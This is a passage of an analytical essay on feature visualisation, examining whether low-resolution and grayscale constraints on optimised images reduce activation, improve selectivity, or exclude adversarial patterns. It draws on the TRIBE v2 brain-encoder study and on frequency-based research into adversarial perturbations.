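Photographs seem to contain little fine colour detail. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.9, brightness accounts for 93% of the total variance. Colour at all scales accounts for the other 7%, and fine detail is only part of that. JPEG compression typically stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* that the brightness channel carries more of the shape and texture. But JPEG also relies on people not noticing the loss, so its success doesn't prove that the detail was absent.

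If fine colour is rare in photographs, a fine coloured pattern in an optimised image probably doesn't show what the unit responds to in photographs. That is a reason to remove fine colour, but grayscale removes broad colour as well. A gentler constraint would put colour on a coarser grid than brightness, as JPEG does. With a 64×64 grid for brightness and a 16×16 grid for each of two colour channels, the optimiser would control 4,608 numbers. It could make a red patch, but it couldn't directly add coloured detail above about 8 cycles across the image.

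Adversarial changes to photographs can show how much of the harmful texture lies in colour. Pestana and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs on each of three networks and split the changes into a brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. When a strong attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), could change each value by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average size of the changes for ResNet-50 was 9.09 in Y, 5.98 in Cb and 6.10 in Cr.

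Because the formulas for the three channels use different weights, independent noise of equal strength in red, green and blue would make the Y figure 2% to 7% larger than the others. Here it is about 50% larger. Taken at face value, this difference means roughly 55% of the squared size of the change lies along the grey line, compared with a third for independent noise.

The lean towards brightness may be real, but the exact percentages are unreliable. In a simpler one-step attack on the network DenseNet-121, raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.04 increased the size of the change in red, green and blue about fourfold, from 0.26 to 1.01, while the Y figure rose only from 6.40 to 8.10. Y is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, so both figures should have grown by about the same factor.

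In a second experiment, more relevant to grayscale, Pestana and colleagues changed only the brightness channel, which amounts to adding the same number to red, green and blue. These attacks changed no value by more than 0.01 and succeeded on 100% of the images for all three networks. The PGD attack in full colour succeeded on 90.6% to 94.1%.

They conclude that concentrating on brightness makes an attack more effective. However, a full-colour search can make every change a brightness-only search can, so its best result can't be worse. The lower figures must come from a less effective search. In another table in the paper, PGD in full colour with the same limit cut ResNet-50's accuracy on the same set of images to 0.0%. The experiment does show that changing brightness alone is enough to fool these networks, so removing colour leaves plenty of room for adversarial patterns.

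Even so, grayscale may remove a larger share of adversarial texture than of natural content, if colour makes up nearly half of an adversarial change but only 7% of the variation in photographs. This advantage may not last through a long search, because the optimiser can still make all its changes in brightness.

### Units that need colour

A unit can still respond to a property that accounts for only a small share of the variation in photographs. For example, the activations of three units might depend on an image's average red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1.

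| Activation | Highest in colour | Highest in grayscale |
|---|---|---|
| R − G | 1, for a red image | 0, for every image |
| R + G + B | 3, for a white image | 3, for a white image |
| R − G/2 | 1, for a red image | 0.5, for a white image |

The first unit gives the same output for every grayscale image. Its gradient with respect to the shared value y is 1 − 1 = 0, so optimisation never changes the starting image. The second unit loses nothing. The third is the most likely to mislead a researcher, because its activation rises as expected and the search ends with a bright image, but that image doesn't show that red raises the unit's activation or that green lowers it.

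Some units in image classifiers depend on colour. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised an image for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron together, and got a black-and-white mosaic. A grayscale search couldn't reveal that the first neuron favours black-and-white images, because every image in the search would lack colour. This one example doesn't show how common such units are. The loss is easier to see for output classes. The red and black spots in the ladybird image described earlier would become grey and black.

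The same problem affects Bladon and Bent's images of the visual area V4. They describe V4 as responding to curvature, fragments of shapes and patches of colour, but they use grayscale for all seven brain regions in their main results. The V4 images contain curves, which fits the response to curvature, but they can't show whether the encoder has learned the preference for colour. Bladon and Bent report a colour version only for the face area.

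### Grayscale and colour stimuli for real neurons

Testing optimised images on living neurons shows whether a grayscale image can still capture a neuron's real preference. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed each of five mice 5,000 ImageNet photographs in grayscale while recording more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). They then trained a network to predict the responses. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they optimised an image to maximise the predicted response, and on later days showed these images to the same mouse.

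They compared each optimised image with one from a simpler, essentially linear model of the same neuron, after matching brightness and contrast. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the optimised image. This difference was statistically significant for 228 neurons, while 10 responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image. In one mouse, they also compared the optimised image with the best of 5,000 new photographs for each neuron, cropped to the area that affected its response. The optimised image produced a stronger response in 114 of 150 neurons, significantly so in 52, while the photograph produced a significantly stronger response in 11.

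Walker and colleagues worked in grayscale and still found images that strongly drive real neurons. But neither grayscale nor the network's small input, 64 by 36 pixels, prevented fine noise. To suppress it, they averaged the gradients of four networks, blurred the image after every step and reduced the high frequencies in the gradient.

Some fine black-and-white detail was also genuine. The finished images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and irregular dots. They had more high-frequency detail than the linear model's images and usually produced stronger responses. The recordings supported such patterns, though a researcher who saw a checkerboard in an optimised image might dismiss it as adversarial.

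Because the photographs were grey, the experiment couldn't reveal any preference for colour. Mice see ultraviolet (UV) and green light. *Neuronal Representation of Ultraviolet Visual Stimuli in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2015) found that similar proportions of V1 neurons respond to UV and to visible light, with similar preferences for patterns. That suggests greyscale images can capture much of the spatial preference, but it doesn't show whether neurons compare the two colours.

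Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, optimised images in UV and green for neurons in mouse V1. For most neurons, the two channels of the optimised image rose and fell together, so a grayscale version would keep most of the pattern. Few neurons preferred opposite changes in UV and green with these stimuli.

A grayscale optimiser would miss how much of each colour a neuron prefers. Franke and colleagues compared optimised images for quiet and active periods, using 5,610 neurons from six mice. When the animals were active, the preferred colour shifted towards UV but the spatial pattern hardly changed, so grayscale images for the two states would have looked nearly identical. Widening the pupils of quiet mice with eye drops produced the same shift, which suggests that the extra light reaching the retina caused it.

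Colour was essential for one type of cell in the retina. For *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,388 cells from 32 mouse retinas. Their stimuli included films of natural scenes in green and UV. They trained a network on a subset of the cells and used it to optimise short film clips. The network predicted that one type, transient suppressed-by-contrast cells, would respond most strongly when green became darker and UV became brighter, and further recordings confirmed this.

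Like the R − G unit, these cells prefer a contrast between two colour channels, which a grayscale clip can't contain because it brightens or darkens both channels together. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the cells help mice detect when their view moves across the horizon from the ground, which reflects mostly green light, to the sky, which is richer in UV. The function of this cell type had been disputed, and a search in grayscale would not have revealed the colour preference behind this suggestion.

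## What do low resolution and grayscale cost in activation, and what do they gain in selectivity?

Low resolution and grayscale can lower activation, because they rule out images that might have scored higher. There is very little data on by how much. The most direct comparison comes from Bladon and Bent's study of a brain encoder, where removing colour lowered the activation of the face area by about 1%. Bladon and Bent also report that starting at low resolution made the image for that area nearly four times as selective, but this figure is a ratio that becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero.

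### A smaller set of images can still give a higher score

Let J(x) be the score that the search tries to maximise, X the set of all images, and S a smaller set, such as the grayscale images. Then

max of J over S ≤ max of J over X

because every image in S also belongs to X.

Gradient ascent doesn't always find the best image, though. In the earlier example, f = a + 3b − 10ab, where a was coarse shape, b was fine texture, and both lay between 0 and 1. Suppose a can go up to 5 instead. A search over both from a = b = 0 still ends with pure texture, where f = 3. If the researcher fixes b at 0, the search reaches a = 5, where f = 5. The restricted search does better, even though the unrestricted one could have reached the same image.

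In practice, restricted searches sometimes reach lower scores and sometimes higher ones. When Nguyen and colleagues added restrictions such as a slight blur at every step, the images for many classes never reached 99% confidence, a level that plain gradient ascent had quickly passed. In Fel and colleagues' tests, MACO scored slightly lower than the Fourier method when neither used random transformations, but higher when each used its own set of transformations.

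No similar inequality holds for selectivity, because the effect of removing texture depends on which other units respond to it. In this invented example, a coarse shape activates the target by 0.30 and other units by 0.05, and a texture adds 0.10 to every unit that responds to it.

| Image | Target | Other units | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Shape, with texture that activates every unit | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
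| Shape, with texture that activates only the target | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.35 |

Removing the texture that activates every unit more than doubles the selectivity ratio but leaves the difference unchanged. If the texture activates only the target, removing it lowers both measures, so a constraint can make an image cleaner but less selective.

### The encoder

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, introduced the encoder, TRIBE v2. It predicts the results of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. The researchers, at Meta, trained it on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people who watched videos or listened to speech, and tested it on recordings from 695 others. For any video, it predicts the response at about 20,000 points on the surface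 of the brain.

TRIBE v2 predicts brain responses from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer trained on video. An optimised image can therefore exploit quirks of either network.

There is separate evidence that the encoder has learned the face area's preference for faces. d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it photographs from a standard fMRI experiment, each shown for one second. In the face area, its predictions for faces differed greatly from those for other images, as in real recordings. Comparing places with other images similarly identified the place area. A search targeting the face area should therefore find something like a face if it works well.

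### The search

Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and adjusted a single still image. V-JEPA 2 takes 64 frames of video, so they repeated the image 64 times. V-JEPA 2 processes frames in pairs. All the pairs were identical, so they computed only one, which cut the work by a factor of 32.

Images were made for seven brain regions. V1, V2, V3 and V4 are successive stages of visual processing, with early stages responding to small edges and later ones to curves and fragments of shapes. MT responds to motion. The other two are the fusiform face area (FFA) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA).

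The main setting combines the 64×64 grid of Fourier coefficients with grayscale, which leaves the optimiser with 4,096 free values, one forty-eighth of the 196,608 in a full-size colour image. We can't infer from this reduction how much activation is lost, because the other 192,512 values add little if the region hardly responds to fine or coloured patterns.

The search minimises the loss

L = −T + βE + λ‖S‖²

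where T is the average predicted activation of the target region, E is the average over the rest of the cortex, and S is the list of Fourier coefficients. With β = 1 and λ = 0.001, this means making T − E as large as possible, with a small penalty on the coefficients. Bladon and Bent subtract E because maximising T alone tended to activate many regions at once.

The inequality above therefore applies to the whole loss rather than to T. Suppose a grayscale image has T = 0.34 and E = 0.05, while a colour image has T = 0.32 and E = 0.01. Ignoring the penalty, the colour image is better (T − E is 0.31 against 0.29), although it activates the target less. A search with more freedom can end with a lower target activation even if it finds the best possible image.

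Subtracting E also removes one reason for texture to appear, because a pattern that raises activation equally across the whole cortex leaves T − E unchanged. Texture that raises activation more in the target region than in the rest of the cortex still increases T − E.

Bladon and Bent ran five random starts for each region and used the one with the highest target activation for their main figures. They stopped at five because they ran all the work on a single consumer graphics card.

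### What the images looked like

From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more organised. The V1 images were densely filled with small edges and swirls, and the V4 images had curves two to three times as large. The V1 and V2 images were sometimes hard to tell apart. All five images for the face area contained facial features such as eyes, noses and jaws, in different arrangements.

The MT images showed sharp streaks, many of them converging, like a long-exposure photograph of a moving scene. This was unexpected, because a still image repeated 64 times contains no motion. Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 learned to detect signs of motion in single frames, and note that photographs implying motion also activate MT in people.

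MT had the highest activation of the seven regions, at 0.490, but its images aren't necessarily the most faithful. MT has only 38 points in the encoder, against 523 for V1, and it is probably easier to raise the average of a few points than of many. Random noise also gave MT a response of −0.21, whereas responses in the other regions stayed between about −0.02 and 0.04.

### The cost of removing colour

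For the face area, switching from colour to grayscale removed two thirds of the free values and lowered the score by 0.004, from 0.343 to 0.339. The drop can be attributed to that change because both searches used the same grid, number of steps and loss.

The encoder's predictions are on a scale where 0 is roughly the average response and 1 is about one standard deviation above it, so the 0.004 gap between the colour and grayscale faces is tiny. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) gave TRIBE v2 still pictures of two types of chart and compared its predicted responses with an earlier fMRI study. They describe differences of 0.011 and 0.017 as close to zero, even though each was an average over 60 pairs of charts. The gap between the faces is smaller and comes from a single comparison.

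The final activation also varied between random starts, and low-precision arithmetic made even searches from the same start diverge. Bladon and Bent did no significance tests because they had so few runs, so the true drop in activation for the face area could well be zero.

The encoder may also handle grayscale pictures badly, which would make both scores hard to interpret, but Nasirzadeh Orang and While found no sign of this. TRIBE v2 predicted which type of chart would produce the stronger response in 7 of 9 brain areas for colour charts and in 4 of 5 for grayscale charts.

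The result may not extend to other regions. V4, with its preference for patches of colour, could lose much more than the face area.

### Does the coloured texture raise the score?

Bladon and Bent conclude that part of the colour score comes from the textured overlay that only the colour image had, so the grayscale score better measures how strongly the encoder responds to a face.

Their interpretation implies that the colour search ended with a much less effective face than the grayscale search, although it could have made the same one. If the texture contributed 0.09 of the 0.343, about 0.25 is left for the face, while the grayscale face reached 0.339 with no such texture. This is possible. The response may level off as the image improves, so a better face would add little once the texture has raised the response. The penalty on the coefficients also makes face and texture compete for contrast.

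A simpler possibility is that the texture barely affects the encoder, even if it is obvious to a person. The colour search had 8,192 more free values than the grayscale search but gained only 0.004. If coloured texture activated the face area effectively, the gain should have been larger.

I think the second explanation is more likely, but two nearly equal numbers aren't enough to tell. Converting the finished colour image to grayscale and measuring its activation again would be a good start. Either way, grayscale gave a cleaner picture with almost no loss of activation, though the evidence doesn't show that the score was also more faithful.

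The study gives even less evidence of how much low resolution reduces activation. Bladon and Bent reached an activation of 0.339 in the face area on the 64×64 grid, but they don't report a full-resolution figure for comparison.

### The selectivity ratio

For the low-resolution-first curriculum, they report selectivity instead. They divide the target region's activation by the average activation of the other regions:

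selectivity ratio = T / (average over the other regions)

This ratio rose from 3.59 to 13.33 for the face area. The published results don't include the activations behind either figure, and quite different activations could produce the same improvement. The activations in this table are invented to match the published ratios.

| Search | Target | Other regions | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
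| Full-resolution start | 0.34 | 0.095 | 3.59 | 0.245 |
| Curriculum, if the target is unchanged | 0.34 | 0.0255 | 13.33 | 0.314 |
| Curriculum, if the target falls | 0.20 | 0.015 | 13.33 | 0.185 |

In the second row, the curriculum suppresses the other regions without reducing the target's activation. In the third, the target loses about 40% of its activation, and the difference between it and the other regions shrinks. The ratio of the target's activation to that of the other regions is 13.33 in both rows.

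The ratio also becomes unstable when the average of the other regions is near zero, which happens easily here because predictions can be negative. Bladon and Bent list the activation of all seven regions for each of their main grayscale images, so readers can calculate the ratio over the six non-target regions.

| Target | Target activation | Average of the other six | Ratio | Highest other region |
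|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | −0.039 | −4.0 | V2, 0.123 |
| V2 | 0.138 | 0.013 | 10.8 | V1, 0.158 |
| V3 | 0.179 | 0.109 | 1.6 | V4, 0.251 |
| V4 | 0.292 | 0.074 | 4.0 | Face area, 0.144 |
| MT | 0.490 | 0.047 | 10.4 | Face area, 0.152 |
| Face area | 0.339 | 0.006 | 55 | MT, 0.189 |
| Place area | 0.266 | −0.034 | −7.7 | V4, 0.132 |

The face area had a ratio of 55 even though other regions also responded. MT reached 0.189 and V4 reached 0.120, but the place area was at −0.147 and V1 and V2 were also negative, so their average was almost exactly zero.

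A small improvement can turn the ratio negative. If the face image had activated MT by 0.17 instead of 0.189, the ratio would be 113. At 0.15, which is better still, the ratio would be about −1,000.

V2 has the second-highest ratio in the table, although its image activates V1 more strongly than V2 itself (0.158 against 0.138). The ratio is still high because the same image lowers MT's activation to −0.320. Bladon and Bent overlook this when they write that only V3's image activates another region more strongly than its target.

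Statisticians have long known that an estimated ratio can be badly wrong when its denominator is noisy and too close to zero, as Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*. If the denominator isn't significantly different from zero, a valid confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded, so the data can't rule out arbitrarily large values.

The same noise therefore changes the 13.33 ratio more than the 3.59 ratio. If the target activation is exactly 0.34 in both cases and the average of the other regions is uncertain by 0.01 either way, the lower ratio could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.0, and the higher one from about 9.6 to 22.

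The rise from 3.59 to 13.33 may still reflect a real improvement, since under these assumptions the two ranges don't overlap. But the study tested only one region and doesn't report how much the results varied across repeated runs. The curriculum had no clear advantage in grayscale, so its benefit in the first experiment may have come from avoiding texture that grayscale removes anyway, or may have been partly luck.

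### Measuring selectivity by comparison

Taking the difference between the target and the other regions avoids dividing by nearly zero. It is also closer to what the search maximises and to how neuroscientists usually compare responses. On this measure, the face image activates its target region more than the other six by 0.333 on average, the place image by 0.300 and the V3 image by only 0.070. This fits the impression that the face and place images are much more specific than the V3 image.

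An average can still be low when one region is strongly activated, and the loss has the same weakness. MT's 38 points make up about 0.2% of the cortex outside the face area, so raising MT's activation by 0.19 increases E by less than 0.0004. This helps explain why the face image activates MT so strongly.

Bladon and Bent had earlier tried subtracting only V4 and MT, the two regions that face images tended to activate most, with a weight of β = 0.3.

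| What the loss subtracts | Face area | V4 | MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the cortex | 0.339 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| V4 and MT | 0.289 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Subtracting only V4 and MT lowered the face area's activation by 15% but increased its lead over the stronger of the two from 0.15 to 0.18. Bladon and Bent prefer the global version because it is simpler and gives a higher target activation. Subtracting only V4 and MT looks better for a researcher who mainly wants to distinguish the face area from its closest competitors, although Bladon and Bent don't report how this affected the remaining regions.

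Changing the loss, without any new limit on the image, traded activation for selectivity much more clearly than anything they report for grayscale.

Another way to measure selectivity is to fix the region and compare images. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) optimised images for five brain regions using an encoder built on an image classifier, with Fourier coefficients and random transformations, then showed them to two people in an fMRI scanner. For each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for the first person, but only in the face area for the second.

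Four people then viewed images made from the average predictions for four others. The face area, a body area and V3 each responded significantly more to the images made for it, so the preferences weren't specific to the people whose data had produced the images.

In the same kind of comparison, Bladon and Bent's predicted activations show six of the seven regions responding most strongly to their own image. The exception is V1, which responds slightly more to the V2 image (0.158) than to its own (0.155). The face area reaches 0.339 for its own image and at most 0.152 for any other.

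This is better evidence of selectivity than a ratio of 55, because it compares responses within a single region and involves no division. But the responses are predictions from the same encoder that guided the search. There is also no matching table for full-resolution colour images, so we can't tell how much of the selectivity comes from low resolution and grayscale.

### Is the image stronger than a real face?

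One might expect low resolution and grayscale to leave the optimiser with only weakly activating images. Bladon and Bent compared the grayscale face image with random noise and two ordinary pictures of faces.

| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised grayscale image | 0.339 |

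Both pictures were converted to grayscale but kept at 256×256, so the photograph could contain much finer detail than the optimised image. The optimised image still activated the face area about four times as much as the photograph. The paper calls it a super-stimulus, an optimised image that activates a unit more than natural images of whatever the unit seems to respond to most.

The "four times" ratio also depends on which activation is treated as zero. If the response to noise is the baseline, the response to the optimised image is about 3.6 times the response to the photograph. For the line drawing, the same change lowers the ratio from 8.7 to 6.1. The difference of 0.259 between the optimised image and the photograph is the same for any baseline.

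A single photograph is also a weak test. Bladon and Bent say they used one picture of each kind only to give a sense of scale, yet they also write that gradient ascent finds patterns stronger than anything in the natural distribution. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) applies a much stricter test for a super-stimulus, comparing an optimised image with all 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet. For one example unit, the best photograph scored 40.55 and the optimised image scored 72.42. That search was constrained too, because it covered only images that a generator could produce, so a constraint need not bring the activation below that of natural photographs.

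The same work found that samples of the size neuroscientists normally use contain nothing close to the best photograph, so one portrait could easily be far below the best one. The optimised image might still beat every photograph of a face, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

The encoder may also underestimate the response to the photograph because it learned from moving pictures. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) calls the use of still images "significantly out-of-distribution", meaning very different from the training data, because a repeated photograph lacks natural motion. Bladon and Bent describe the mismatch as mild. Their optimised image was also still, but the search had 3,000 steps to find something that worked in that format.

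Ordinary video produces responses on a similar scale. For a 52-second colour clip with sound, Nasirzadeh Orang and While report that the middle 95% of TRIBE v2's predictions ran from about −0.35 to 0.54, with an average of 0.07. The photograph's 0.080 is close to that average, and 0.339 is well within the range. The range probably describes single points on the cortex, and the average of the face area's 104 points should vary less, so 0.339 is more unusual than the range suggests. Even so, these figures are not evidence that only an artificial image could produce it.

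### The highest activation and the clearest face

Activation doesn't reliably measure how well an image shows a region's preference. Bladon and Bent found that, of the five face images, the one with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most facelike. The clearest face their method produced, with a well-defined eye, a symmetrical brow, a nose and a mouth, had a lower score. They used it in the main figure in place of the image from one of the five starts, and they mention the substitution in the caption. The face area's column therefore looks somewhat better than an ordinary set of five runs would.

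This also makes it harder to judge a constraint by how much it lowers activation. If a grayscale search loses 0.004 but produces a clearer face, the lost activation may not have come from anything a researcher wanted. A constraint that raised activation could also make the picture harder to recognise.

Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by looking at several runs, without relying on the score. That works for the face area because people already know to look for a face. But it favours images that confirm what the researcher expected, so it would be a poor way to discover that a region prefers something else.

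None of the five images for the place area looked like a place. All five contained similar patterns of straight, mostly horizontal and diagonal lines, and the best one reached 0.266. The lines might come from the edges of buildings and rooms, but Bladon and Bent describe them only as consistent patterns of straight lines, and say that this is the region they are least comfortable interpreting.

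## Can adversarial patterns survive in a low-resolution or grayscale image?

Adversarial patterns can survive in a low-resolution or grayscale image. Lowering the resolution removes the finest patterns, which are often the most efficient at changing a network's response, but networks also respond to smooth patterns that mean nothing to a person.

The usual argument for low resolution assumes that adversarial patterns are fine-grained. Bladon and Bent make this argument in their appendix, where they write that restricting the parameters "stops the optimizer from cheating its way to activation". But they describe the overlay on their own colour image as high-frequency adversarial texture, even though the search that produced it had the same limit as their grayscale searches, about 32 cycles per image width. If their description is right, the limit did not prevent adversarial texture.

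Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have tested the assumption more directly, by allowing the attack to use only coarse waves.

### Attacks without fine detail

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) searched for small changes that would make a ResNet-50 misclassify photographs. They wrote each change as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG compression does, and adjusted only the coarsest waves in each direction.

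| Waves allowed in each direction | Values the search could adjust | Attacks that succeeded | Typical change, out of 255 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56% | 3.2 |

The last column is the square root of the average squared change, converted to brightness levels. With only the lowest eighth of the waves, the search had 98% fewer values to adjust and still succeeded every time, but the changes were about 1.6 times as large. Nobody would notice these changes in the photographs. Viewed on their own, they became smoother as the limit tightened.

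Guo and colleagues also added random noise to 1,000 photographs, without any search. For the same overall size, noise made of coarse waves misled the network much more often than ordinary pixel noise, and noise limited to the lowest eighth of frequencies worked best. A typical coarse change therefore affects this network more than a typical fine one. This fits the earlier point that fine waves fill an unconstrained image partly because there are so many of them.

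Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether the attacks succeeded because of the coarse waves themselves or only because a smaller search is easier. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, they gave attacks the same number of waves from the low, middle or high part of the spectrum, or from random parts of it. The low-frequency attacks always did best on 1,000 test images, so the coarse waves made the difference.

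Low-frequency attacks were more successful than unrestricted ones only when the network had some defence, such as adversarial training. Against undefended networks, they were less successful. Most feature visualisation uses undefended networks, so limiting the image to low frequencies probably prevents the optimiser from using some effective patterns.

### The limits on one scale

The cosine waves in these experiments increase in frequency by half a cycle per image width at each step, so the first 28 waves in each direction reach about 14 cycles. The Fourier waves that Bladon and Bent use increase by whole cycles, and a 64×64 grid reaches 32 cycles per image width.

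| Limit | Highest frequency (cycles per image width) | Free values per colour channel |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lowest thirty-second | 3.5 | 49 |
| Guo and colleagues, lowest sixteenth | 7 | 196 |
| Guo and colleagues, lowest eighth | 14 | 784 |
| Sharma and colleagues, tightest limit | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sharma and colleagues, next limit | 32 | 4,096 |
| Bladon and Bent | 32 | 4,096 |

Guo and colleagues' attacks on the ResNet-50 all succeeded under a resolution limit more than twice as strict as Bladon and Bent's. Those attacks adjusted only 2,352 values across all three colours, while Bladon and Bent's optimiser adjusts 4,096 even in grayscale.

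A much tighter limit wouldn't be practical. Guo and colleagues had to lower the limit to 3.5 cycles before nearly half the attacks failed. That is about as much detail as a picture 7 pixels wide can hold, which is too little to show a recognisable face.

### Which frequencies is a network vulnerable to?

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNet-18 networks one frequency at a time and found that the vulnerable frequencies depended on the training images. High-frequency changes did the most damage to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, but for networks trained on ImageNet the damaging changes were at low and middle frequencies. The pattern was similar for a VGG-16 and for shrunken ImageNet photographs. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise.

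They also trained networks on images with a random 90% of the waves in the coarsest quarter of the spectrum removed. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network evidently depends much more on coarse structure, and coarse changes also damage it more. If networks are generally vulnerable at the frequencies they rely on, no cut-off can cleanly separate adversarial patterns from useful ones.

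"High frequency" also means different things for different datasets. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide, so it can hold at most 16 cycles across its width. Even the finest attack on it, enlarged to fill a 256-pixel image, would be well within Bladon and Bent's limit. Evidence from CIFAR-10 that adversarial patterns are "high-frequency" therefore doesn't imply that a 64×64 grid would exclude them.

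Later work supports the finding that the frequencies an attack uses depend on the training data, and adds that they also depend on the model's architecture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on an ordinary vision transformer use high frequencies less when it was trained on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that, on CIFAR-10 and other sets of small images, attacks on convolutional networks worked mainly through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on vision transformers worked mainly through low and middle ones.

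V-JEPA 2, which supplies the features for Bladon and Bent's brain encoder, is a vision transformer. If the same trend holds for it, a band limit would protect it less than it would protect a convolutional network. But V-JEPA 2 is far larger than those classifiers and learned from video, so this is only a reason for caution.

### Recent vision-language models

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much fine detail matters in models that connect images with text. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, on 400 test questions. They changed no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time when the changes were limited to low frequencies, 82% when they were limited to high frequencies and 81% with no restriction.

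Random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whichever frequencies it contained, so much of the attacks' success may reflect how unstable the answers were. The attacks' success rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that frequency hardly matters.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that a low-frequency attack on CLIP had to change the image by up to 16 levels to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack limited to 2, and it left conspicuous wavy marks. They also removed increasing amounts of fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and adversarial versions of them. CLIP's internal description changed gradually for the ordinary photographs but abruptly for the adversarial versions.

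This is the best evidence for a band limit. In CLIP, fine patterns are by far the most efficient way to change the response, so an optimiser will use them if it can. Removing them leaves only patterns that are about an eighth as efficient. Whether that is enough depends on how large the patterns are allowed to be.

### Altering a photograph and building an image

An attack has to keep its changes small so that the photograph still looks the same, but feature visualisation has no such requirement. An optimiser that starts from mid-grey can change each pixel by about 127 levels in either direction, eight times as much as the coarse attack on CLIP needed. Bladon and Bent's penalty on the coefficients discourages strong contrast but sets no maximum. The optimiser can therefore use coarse patterns that would be too conspicuous in an attack.

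Feature visualisation also has a harder goal, which is to activate one chosen unit as strongly as possible. Guo and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, and a small disturbance may be enough to cause one. Coarse patterns might easily change a network's answer without being able to activate a particular unit strongly, so the 100% success rate doesn't directly apply to feature visualisation.

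Experiments that build whole images come closer. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to fool a classifier by making random changes and keeping those that raised its confidence in a class. In one version, every pixel changed independently. In another, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical, repeating shapes. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the images made with the small network reached a median confidence of 88%, compared with 22% for those whose pixels changed independently. People who didn't know the intended class would not have recognised it in either kind of image.

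Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both versions on newer networks and ran them for longer.

| Network | Regular patterns, median confidence | Pixel noise, median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the network used in 2014 | 99% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 82% | 80% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 92% | 99% |

With enough time, pixel noise did about as well as regular patterns or better. The large gap in 2014 seems to have arisen because regular patterns were easier to find. A network can classify an unrecognisable image with high confidence even if the image doesn't look like noise.

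These regular patterns can contain sharp edges, so they don't show what a strict 32-cycle limit would allow. Some also shared features with the real object. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their "baseball" had red stitching on white. The second image is a poor picture of a baseball, but it shows something the network uses to recognise one. Because an unrecognisable image can still be informative, it is hard to say how many of these images were adversarial in the sense that matters for feature visualisation.

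### Can a person spot a smooth adversarial pattern?

In an attack, the photograph makes the change hard to see. An optimised image has no underlying photograph, so a viewer can at least see every broad shape in it. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency changes of up to 16 levels were visible even on a photograph, though the subject remained recognisable. A large smooth pattern should be even easier to notice in an image that contains little else.

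Seeing a pattern in an image doesn't tell us whether it matters to the network. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which 14 people and 76 networks classified grayscale photographs with noise added in one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band makes recognition harder, the person or network must have been using that band. People relied on a band one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest), typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The networks' band was two to four times as wide and extended both lower and higher.

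A 32-cycle limit removes the high frequencies that networks use and people don't. It also removes some of the detail that people rely on most, but leaves all the coarse waves that the networks were more sensitive to than people were. A viewer could easily mistake a pattern of 5 or 10 cycles for shading or background when it contributes much of the activation.

### Patterns without colour

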